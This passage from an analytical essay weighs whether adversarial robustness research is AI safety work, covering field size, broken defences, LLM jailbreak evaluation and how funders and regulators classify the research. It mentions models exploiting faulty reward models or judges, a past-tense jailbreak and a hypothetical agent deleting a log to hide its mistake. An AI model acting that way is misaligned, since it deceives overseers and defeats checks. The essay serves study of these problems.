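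Those figures seem to count against Greenblatt's argument, but exploitation may not be the cause. Even with a perfect scorer, the gain from best-of-n sampling grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n), because very good answers are rare. Aouad and colleagues also collected all their comparisons in advance, while Greenblatt's argument depends on collecting them from the main model as it changes, which may be much more efficient.

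Good feedback is also expensive when AI provides it. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the more reliable AI judge cost 20 times as much as the one that graded every answer in training, so the researchers used it only for periodic checks.

### What would decide between the two views

Greenblatt's argument is persuasive as long as people can recognise a bad answer. He accepts that it fails if the main model can fool them. In that case, a robust oversight helper, such as a model that finds errors people miss, would help. A more robust reward model would not, because it would faithfully predict people's mistaken judgments. The case for robust helpers is therefore strongest in scalable oversight and weakest in ordinary RLHF, even though FAR.AI rated both as high risk.

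An experiment could test the disagreement about how much the lack of robustness slows training. FAR.AI proposed returning the main model to an earlier saved version whenever the reward model improves, and training it again from there. Gleave suggested estimating the slowdown by comparing this method with ordinary RLHF. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with larger models and harder tasks. If the slowdown stayed modest, Greenblatt would be right that companies can simply accept it, but if it grew rapidly, they would be tempted to train against faulty helpers anyway.

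The same experiment could show whether corrected mistakes leave lasting damage. The checkpoint method discards a main model that has learned to exploit the helper, while ordinary RLHF corrects the model and keeps training it. If both methods produced models that behaved equally well outside their training, even when no one appeared to be checking, FAR.AI's fourth premise would look much weaker. The failures to recover that Wolf and colleagues observed are only weak evidence of such damage, because the model was very small and the failures were lower scores, not hidden goals.

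Making a helper more robust can also make the main model more capable. With Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger grader, training kept raising the model's medical score after the weaker grader had stopped helping, an improvement a company could sell. FAR.AI acknowledges that raising general capabilities may be one of the easiest ways to make models more robust, and recommends that safety researchers aim to narrow the gap between average and worst-case performance. For a reward model, that would mean giving undeserved high scores to fewer answers, not just predicting people's ordinary preferences better.

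## What another safety-motivated researcher adds to a crowded field

FAR.AI thinks alignment may depend on robustness but prefers to work on something else. These positions are consistent, because a field can matter for safety and still gain little from one more researcher. O'Gara, who wants robustness to count as safety research, also avoids claiming that it is the best choice for any particular person worried about AI risk.

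### The size of the field

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, kept the best-known list of papers on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018), a reading guide last updated in November 2019, put the total at more than 1,000. When Gleave mentioned the count in October 2024, it was about 10,000. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, Carlini's list stopped at 13,697 entries in September 2025, and a research group at the university has continued it. The group had added 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026, for a total of about 16,500.

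The newer figure is approximate because a program selects the papers. It was trained on Carlini's list and selects any paper it rates as at least 40% likely to belong, including work on poisoned training data. Even so, researchers are publishing about eight such papers a day. If each took one person half a year, that would be the work of about 1,460 people.

The field that calls itself AI safety is probably smaller than robustness research. A 2025 count found 68 active organisations doing technical safety research, with the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff. About 120 of those staff were at organisations working mainly on interpretability, and 11 were at organisations working mainly on AI control. The count is too low because it leaves out many academics and Chinese groups, but even double that number would be below the estimate for robustness.

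### How crowding reduces a newcomer's contribution

Early researchers in a field can take the easiest and most important problems, so later ones tend to add less. A simple model assumes that progress P grows with the logarithm of the number of people, N:

P = K ln N

K stands for how much the field matters. Adding one person to a field of N people raises P by K ln((N + 1)/N), or about K/N. The gain is 0.0198K in a field of 50 people and 0.0010K in a field of 1,000. If the two fields matter equally, the newcomer adds about 20 times as much to the smaller one. The larger field is the better choice only if it matters more than about 20 times as much.

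Nobody has shown that research follows this curve. If progress grew with the square root of N, the newcomer would add only about 4.5 times as much to the smaller field. The model also treats researchers as interchangeable. Someone who has spent ten years breaking defences might add far more to robustness than to a small field they would have to learn from scratch.

The result also depends on how broadly the field is defined. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 robustness researchers work on a part that bears on catastrophic risk, and the other 980 do nothing that helps them. A newcomer to that part joins a field of 20 and adds 2.5 times as much as they would to an equally important field of 50. Much of the disagreement about whether to enter robustness research is about whether it has neglected parts like this.

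### The case against entering

FAR.AI rated robustness low for neglectedness and low to medium for tractability. Its *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says that a solution before transformative AI arrives would be welcome, but that its researchers know of few neglected and tractable ways to find one. Hendrycks, whose 2021 agenda puts robustness first, later co-wrote a post that describes adversarial robustness as well known in the wider machine learning community, and work on making AI systems averse to power or able to make moral decisions as extremely neglected.

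For 2020, Critch gave robustness to unfamiliar inputs 1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 3 for neglect, while research on holding AI developers and systems accountable got 8 and 7. Preference learning, the area that includes RLHF, got 1 for both. Critch also gave robustness 4 for educational value, meaning how much a person worried about extinction risks would learn from the work. Besides commercial incentives, his reason for the low helpfulness score is that robustness researchers seldom think hard about society, so the field overlooks the effects of the technologies it helps to build.

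These scores are for work on changing environments, so they don't settle the value of work on attackers. Critch also defines neglect as too little technical progress compared with what is needed, however many people work on the problem. A field with 16,500 papers and modest progress could still be badly neglected by that definition, even though it is crowded by FAR.AI's, which is based on attention. A newcomer therefore needs to know why so many researchers have made only modest progress.

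### Why so many papers achieved so little

Carlini offered an answer in his talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily until 2020, and on that trend it would have reached about 90% by the time he spoke. Instead it levelled off, while the number of papers grew from the low thousands to almost 10,000. On the logarithmic model, the second tenfold increase in effort should bring as much progress as the first. Returns on this narrow problem seem to have fallen faster than that, although Carlini allows that the problem may have been too hard, since the attacker has full access to the model.

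Much of the effort also went into defences that didn't work. Carlini demonstrated this with a defence from a leading security conference that year. The model classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. The designers' own attack should have lowered that figure, but when Carlini ran it, accuracy on the images tested rose to 100%. The attack was probably pushing in the wrong direction, so he changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

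There are many similar cases. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, count more than 50 defences from leading machine learning venues that later researchers broke, often with standard attacks that existed when the defences were published. They blame a habit of seeking better benchmark results without testing them rigorously, and warn that research on language models risks "treading water" in the same way.

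They expect one discouraging difference. Testing a language model's defences takes so much computing power and human effort that few outsiders will attempt it, so flawed defences may go undetected. Researchers have also lost a useful check on their tests. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always replace it with another, so a defence that survives such an attacker must have been tested badly. With language models, even attackers who may write anything often fail without a lot of manual work, so an attack could fail because the defence is good or because the attacker is poor.

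Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further in a position paper now titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. A misclassified cat is an objective error, but people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. Some of these tests count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a harmless one, as a successful attack. A defence can also score almost perfectly by using a filter that resembles the judge, because the two then miss the same attacks. And companies change their models without announcing it, so a later team may be unable to repeat a result.

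They acknowledge that newer models are generally harder to attack, but attribute this to progress on average-case failures and see hardly any progress on worst-case ones. That is fair if progress means a guarantee, but too harsh if it includes making attacks take more effort, since Anthropic's filters held off paid testers for thousands of hours. A defence that stops all but the most skilled attackers prevents real harm, even if Carlini would still expect to break it.

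### The case for entering

The weak record could be a reason to enter if earlier researchers were working on the wrong problems. Carlini's standard example is a photograph of a cat that a model labels as guacamole after an invisible change. He told his audience that "this is not a real threat", and that it matters only because it reveals a weakness in machine learning generally. *Ares* (2022), which describes a simulator for contests between attackers and defenders, attributes practitioners' lack of interest to the unmotivating threat model in most earlier work. It cites a small survey in which most companies knew about adversarial examples but regarded such attacks as futuristic. If most of the 16,500 papers have little to do with serious attacks, the field is less crowded than it looks.

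That argument has weakened as academics have changed subjects. The August 2026 entries in Waseda University's list include papers on prompt injection in Android apps and on robots that obey instructions written on a piece of paper, alongside more traditional topics such as clothing that hides its wearer from a camera. A person who enters the field to work on prompt injection will join many others already working on it.

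O'Gara expected about 10,000 people to work on AI safety by the end of the decade, and worried that the field's few favourite directions, mainly interpretability and scalable oversight, could not absorb them all. That growth has begun, and research fellowships are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. He thought robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety researchers' work. He also hoped that a few safety researchers working on robustness could draw other people to the more useful parts of the problem. If they did, their number would understate their contribution.

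The logarithmic model gives a way to test his argument. Total progress across several fields is greatest when each field's share of the people equals its share of the total importance, because K/N is then the same everywhere. Suppose robustness has 10% of the importance, and let R be the number of people outside the safety field whose robustness work is relevant to safety. Safety researchers should join them only if

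R < 0.1 × (S + R)

where S is the size of the safety field. With S at 620, R must be below about 69, which is less than 5% of the estimated 1,460 people working on robustness. With S at 10,000, the limit rises to about 1,110, or three-quarters of them. So for a small safety field, entering makes sense only if nearly all the outside work is irrelevant, while a field as large as O'Gara expected should send people even if most of it is useful. The 10% is a guess, and the outside field may also grow, but the calculation shows why the right answer could change within a few years.

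Better evaluation may be a neglected part of the field. Schwinn and colleagues think academics are well placed to provide it, because companies have to balance robustness against usefulness and start-ups may have defences to sell. They recommend simple tasks with a definite answer, so that nobody has to judge whether a response is harmful. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers then know that a successful attack exists, so if a search finds none, the search is at fault.

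Simple tasks could also repeat the mistake of the cat and the guacamole, by giving researchers something easy to measure that no criminal would do. Schwinn and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that people, not automatic searches, discovered that putting a harmful request into the past tense jailbroke most leading models. Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper state whether it investigates a real danger or tries to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. They would accept loose definitions in work on an immediate danger, but want formal problems for the science. A newcomer who is clear about which kind of work they are doing would avoid some of the waste, though a formal problem can still turn out to be as hard as the old one.

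Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that can be solved without first solving adversarial examples. This advice is close to FAR.AI's preference for fault-tolerant methods, and it would lead many newcomers away from robustness. He thought language models might be easier to defend than image models, because an attacker can make far fewer changes to text than to an image. But he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

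### When AI does part of the work

Some of this advice dates from when people were better than programs at attacking language models, as Schwinn and colleagues and Rando and colleagues both reported in 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red was succeeding far more often than human attackers in comparable scenarios. One more person writing jailbreaks by hand therefore adds less than before, at least to a company that has such a tool. Independent testers can't use GPT-Red, so they may fall further behind.

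AI agents might also do the checking that the field lacks. AutoAdvExBench (2025), a benchmark in ML Anthology's publication list *Carlini, Nicholas*, measures how well agents can break published defences by themselves. An agent that did this reliably could test every new image defence soon after it appeared. Testing defences against harmful answers is harder to automate, because the agent needs a judge to determine whether an attack has succeeded. An agent that searches hard enough may find outputs that the judge wrongly counts as successes, just as language models learn to exploit a faulty reward model. People who can define success precisely, or notice that a judge is wrong, should therefore stay useful longer than people who search for attacks.

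So far, AI tools have not visibly increased the number of papers. Waseda's list has 226 for August 2026, slightly below its monthly average of about 244. August may be a slow month, and the count doesn't measure how much work each paper took.

Access to computing power may come to matter more than headcount. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers runs agents that do the work of nine more people, so the field has the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. A newcomer with the same agents does the work of ten people and adds K/1,000, the same as before anyone had agents, while one who can't afford them adds K/10,000, a tenth as much.

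The large developers already have the computing power and staff for this work. Google DeepMind, for example, has teams for jailbreak robustness and for automating alignment research, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. In 2024 Gleave considered adversarial training promising enough to try with more computing power than a nonprofit like FAR.AI could get, and urged the leading developers to use it. A safety-motivated researcher who wants to improve adversarial training will probably achieve more inside one of these companies. A researcher outside them could do more by checking their claims, which takes less computing power and which the companies have less reason to do well.

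## How funders and agencies have classified robustness research

Researchers outside the large developers rely on outside funding, and the funder usually decides how their work is classified. Since 2019, funders have supported robustness research as AI safety, as cybersecurity and as military preparation. Standards bodies and lawmakers use their own categories, and most of them separate attacks from accidents.

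### Open Philanthropy's narrowing interest

Open Philanthropy, a US funder now called Coefficient Giving, began a series of university grants for adversarial robustness around 2021. In the largest, it recommended $1.43 million over three years for Aleksander Mądry at MIT, whose team had formulated the min-max objective. Open Philanthropy said the grant was for work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

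Open Philanthropy gave the same reason for grants of $330,000 each to Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University and David Wagner at Berkeley. It also gave Dimitris Tsipras $330,792 for early-career research at Stanford. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* lists an August 2021 grant of $320,000 to Robin Jia that also covered work on inputs unlike the training data. Open Philanthropy recommended renewals of $114,000 for two graduate students in Cihang Xie's lab at Santa Cruz and $343,235 for Aditi Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon.

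The seven grants total about $3.2 million, and all fall under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI. They supported both Tsipras, who had proved that robustness can lower ordinary accuracy, and Xie, who had led the AdvProp study, which used attacks to raise accuracy.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was more selective. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for 21 areas of technical safety research, divided into five groups. The first group was adversarial machine learning, and four of the five areas in it were among the funder's favourites. Open Philanthropy was mainly concerned that AI systems might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. On that view, a jailbreak is interesting mainly as evidence of how well training can make a model obey a rule.

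Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), asked for research on inputs that make a model competently pursue a forbidden goal. It excluded research on inputs that merely confuse the model, because the funder expected better general capabilities to solve that problem. It also preferred research on misbehaviour that nobody had tried to cause, which it called safety, to research on misbehaviour caused by an attacker, which it called security.

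Suppose an AI agent deletes a log while tidying a company's files. If it did so to hide its own mistake, the failure is exactly what the funder wanted people to study. If an attacker tricked it, the case still qualifies but is less interesting. If it misread the file's name, the case does not qualify. Much of the 2021 agenda's work on unusual inputs would fall into the last group.

The guide also called for alternatives to adversarial training, on the grounds that it generalises poorly in language models and reduces their general capabilities. Experiments by Howe and colleagues support the claim about poor generalisation better than the claim about reduced capabilities, though they covered only simple classification tasks.

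Coefficient Giving still counts robustness among its aims after changing its name. My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* describes the technical safety research the fund supports as making advanced AI "more trustworthy, robust, controllable and aligned".

### A safety programme that excluded attackers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) drew the boundary between safety and capabilities research differently. In February 2023, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) announced $20 million in grants over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million contribution, a quarter of the planned total.

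NSF counted robustness, resilience to tail risks and safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings as kinds of safety. But it excluded proposals for research on securing systems against adversaries, and for any project that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better standard performance, such as higher accuracy on ordinary tasks.

Like Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, the rule about by-products requires a project to do something for safety that ordinary progress would not. But the rule is easier to satisfy, because a project aimed directly at rare failures could qualify even if it also made the system much more capable.

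NSF gave no reason for excluding adversaries, but it probably did so because it already had a separate cybersecurity programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. The exclusion was odd for Open Philanthropy, which had been funding adversarial robustness research as a means to safety and was now helping to fund a safety programme that excluded it.

The first awards totaled $10.9 million across 11 projects, according to NSF. At least five dealt with unfamiliar or rare conditions. One team planned to stress-test machine-learning-based power systems under rare or unexpected events. Another, at the University of Virginia, would search for realistic but rare situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software to prevent those failures. The Virginia project had "adversarial scenarios" in its title, but those scenarios need not involve an attacker. Although NSF had excluded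 adversaries as a threat, researchers could still use adversarial search to find failures.

### Defence money

Four years earlier, in February 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had launched a programme on the same problem called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), described a self-driving car that mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit, and called such attacks an "acute safety challenge". Intel, which led one of the research teams with Georgia Tech, described its part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort to improve cybersecurity.

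The technical aims were much the same under either name. DARPA wanted defences against broad classes of attack instead of one known attack, and a theory of why models are vulnerable. On its *GARD* page, DARPA complains that common measures of robustness may have little relevance to security, much as Gilmer and colleagues did. The programme therefore tested defences in realistic scenarios, and DARPA (2021) publicly released its testing platform, tools and data.

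DARPA's language has since become more military. In March 2025, DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) introduced SABER, a 24-month programme to build a team that attacks the armed forces' own AI-controlled ground vehicles and aircraft to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, much earlier work dealt with natural changes in conditions, and the security risks of battlefield AI are still largely unknown. If the programme succeeds, soldiers should be able to trust these systems to complete their missions. A drone that is harder to deceive may be less likely to strike the wrong target, but an army can also use it in more places.

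DARPA and NSF announced a joint program, AI Forge, in June 2026 to fund university-led projects on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. One reason for the program, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) report, is that companies neglect these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", which is the usual argument for counting robustness as safety research. Another reason, which DARPA's *AI Forge* page states as a hypothesis, is that the research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Critics of robustness research expect and fear that effect.

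The two claims are compatible if companies would gain from the research eventually but too slowly or uncertainly to pay for it themselves. One of the five robustness challenges in DARPA's report, which concerns systems that keep learning from new data in the field, shows how this might work. Such systems could adapt to changing conditions, but an enemy could corrupt the data a little at a time. The report states that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and calls for research on securing the process. Success would prevent a kind of attack and make a new capability practical to use.

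NSF's description has changed more than DARPA's. In 2023, NSF presented robustness to rare events as a safety requirement that better accuracy could not meet. In NSF's 2026 announcement, assistant director Erwin Gianchandani said that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. Although the 2023 programme left out attackers and AI Forge concentrates on them, within three and a half years NSF went from calling one kind of robustness safety to promoting another as a source of capabilities.

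### Standards and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) focuses more on what can go wrong than on why people do the research. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST discusses robustness mainly under "valid and reliable", as the ability to keep performing well in varied circumstances, and puts adversarial examples and poisoned training data under "secure and resilient". "Safe" is a separate characteristic, which NIST defines as not endangering life, health, property or the environment. Robustness may help a system meet that definition.

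NIST also publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, finalized in 2024 and revised in 2025. It sorts attacks by features such as the attacker's knowledge, access and goal, which may be to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers or extract private data. These are computer security terms, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) included adversarial machine learning in a session on "AI and Cybersecurity Projects". But the session also included the Risk Management Framework, so NIST was evidently using that label loosely.

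The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division in law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The robustness provisions cover errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. They allow backups and fail-safe plans as remedies, so a company could satisfy part of the robustness requirement without changing the model. Attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples come under cybersecurity.

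A separate rule in the EU AI Act, Article 55, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against adversaries to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act thus treats an attack on a recruitment system as a cybersecurity problem, and adversarial testing of a leading chatbot as a way to prevent large-scale harm.

High-risk systems do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the deadline for stand-alone systems in eight sensitive areas by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the law is expected to take full effect.

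Supporters of the amendment cited simplification and competitiveness. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, but in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU mainly gave itself more time. Neither argument depends on new findings about whether robustness prevents harm.

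### Institutes that dropped the word "safety"

Two governments have changed the label they use for much the same work. According to NIST, its US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. FedScoop reports that NIST renamed the institute's consortium of outside organisations and changed its scope about a year later. The centre still tests how well leading models withstand new attacks, and NIST (2026) lists these tests as "Agent Security Evaluations".

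Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It later helped design and sponsor the prompt injection competition described earlier, which had a prize fund of $40,000. Several of the companies whose models were attacked also sponsored the competition. Dziemian and colleagues gave the complete results to the British and American institutes to support what they call robustness research. The sponsors did not have to agree on whether this was safety or capabilities research, because a government could use such data to prevent crime and a company could use it to improve a product.

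### Evidence or mandate

Funders and agencies would label the same mistake differently. Suppose a medical model misses a tumour, either because the scan comes from an unusual machine or because someone has altered the image. The patient suffers the same harm either way. The table shows how each body's categories would apply, leaving aside its other funding conditions.

| | Unusual scan | Altered scan |
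|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants from about 2021 | AI safety | AI safety |
| NSF's safety programme, 2023 | Safety | Out of scope |
| Open Philanthropy's guide, 2025 | Set aside as an incompetent failure | Set aside as an incompetent failure |
| AI Forge, 2026 | Not part of adversarial robustness | Adversarial robustness, for national security |
| NIST's framework | Validity and reliability | Security and resilience |
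| Article 15 of the AI Act | Robustness | Cybersecurity |

These differences mostly follow each body's mandate. DARPA exists to prepare for enemies, so it concentrates on attackers. NSF can leave attackers to another programme. A regulator has to divide duties among companies and inspectors, and stopping intruders and testing for faults often require different specialists. The renamed institutes are the clearest case, because their work on attacks changed much less than their names.

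Agencies can reasonably sort research by mandate, but this sorting can't settle whether robustness research reduces danger more than it speeds up AI. For example, NSF's decision to exclude adversaries was not a finding that research on adversaries doesn't improve safety.

Two of the funders' rules depend on claims about the effects of improving AI systems. NSF assumed that higher accuracy alone would not make systems safe in rare conditions. In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy expected incompetent failures to disappear as models improve. The evidence partly supports both, since more capable models cope better with unusual inputs but are still inconsistent. The Go program KataGo fits Open Philanthropy's expectation less well, because attackers could still exploit its incompetent blunders after it had become superhuman.

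The choice of label also changes how large the safety field appears. The earlier estimates were about 620 full-time staff at safety organisations and about 1,460 people working on robustness. If both groups count as safety researchers and do not overlap, the field has about 2,080 people, and 70% of them work on robustness. Under NSF's 2023 rule, almost none of the 1,460 would count. Anyone who reports that safety research is growing or shrinking therefore needs to say whether they include robustness researchers.

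### Whether applicants relabel their work

If funders' categories are this flexible, applicants may be able to exploit them. Ren and colleagues describe three ways capabilities work can get labeled as safety research. People may assume that anything by a well-known safety team is about safety. Companies may use the label for good publicity. Researchers may describe their work in terms of safety to appeal to grant-makers, even when the main advance is in capabilities.

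The charge about grants is an argument from incentives. Ren and colleagues measured benchmarks and did not examine grant applications or awards. Their closest evidence about robustness is a change in how researchers scored it. Early researchers studying corrupted images proposed scores that adjusted for a model's ordinary accuracy, but later researchers increasingly used scores that rise with general capability. This made it easier to present a better model as a safer one, though it doesn't show that anybody misled a funder.

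The timing of the early grants counts somewhat against the charge. Mądry and Tsipras had published well-known work on adversarial robustness by 2018, about three years before Open Philanthropy's series began, so they had not started working on it to win that money. The grants were also small for a field already producing thousands of papers. The 2025 request offered about 12 times as much as all seven grants together, which would have made relabelling more tempting.

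Funders seem to have anticipated that applicants might relabel other work as safety research. NSF required proposals to include sections explaining what safety meant for the system, how the applicants would establish it and how they would test the result. If a proposal lacked these sections, NSF returned it without review. Such rules make relabelling harder, but applicants also learn from them what to write.

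In US public funding, the incentive to present work as safety research may have reversed since 2025. A team studying data poisoning fell outside NSF's safety programme in 2023, but it could apply to AI Forge by stressing national security and faster adoption. Some researchers who care mainly about preventing harm will probably describe their work in those terms, which would make safety work look like capabilities work, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues feared.

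Grant records could test both possibilities. An investigator could compare each application with the papers that followed and check whether the team measured a reduction in some danger as well as ordinary performance. Rejected applications would be especially informative. If the applicants continued the same project and presented it to another funder as a way to build better products, they had probably used the safety label for little more than attracting money.
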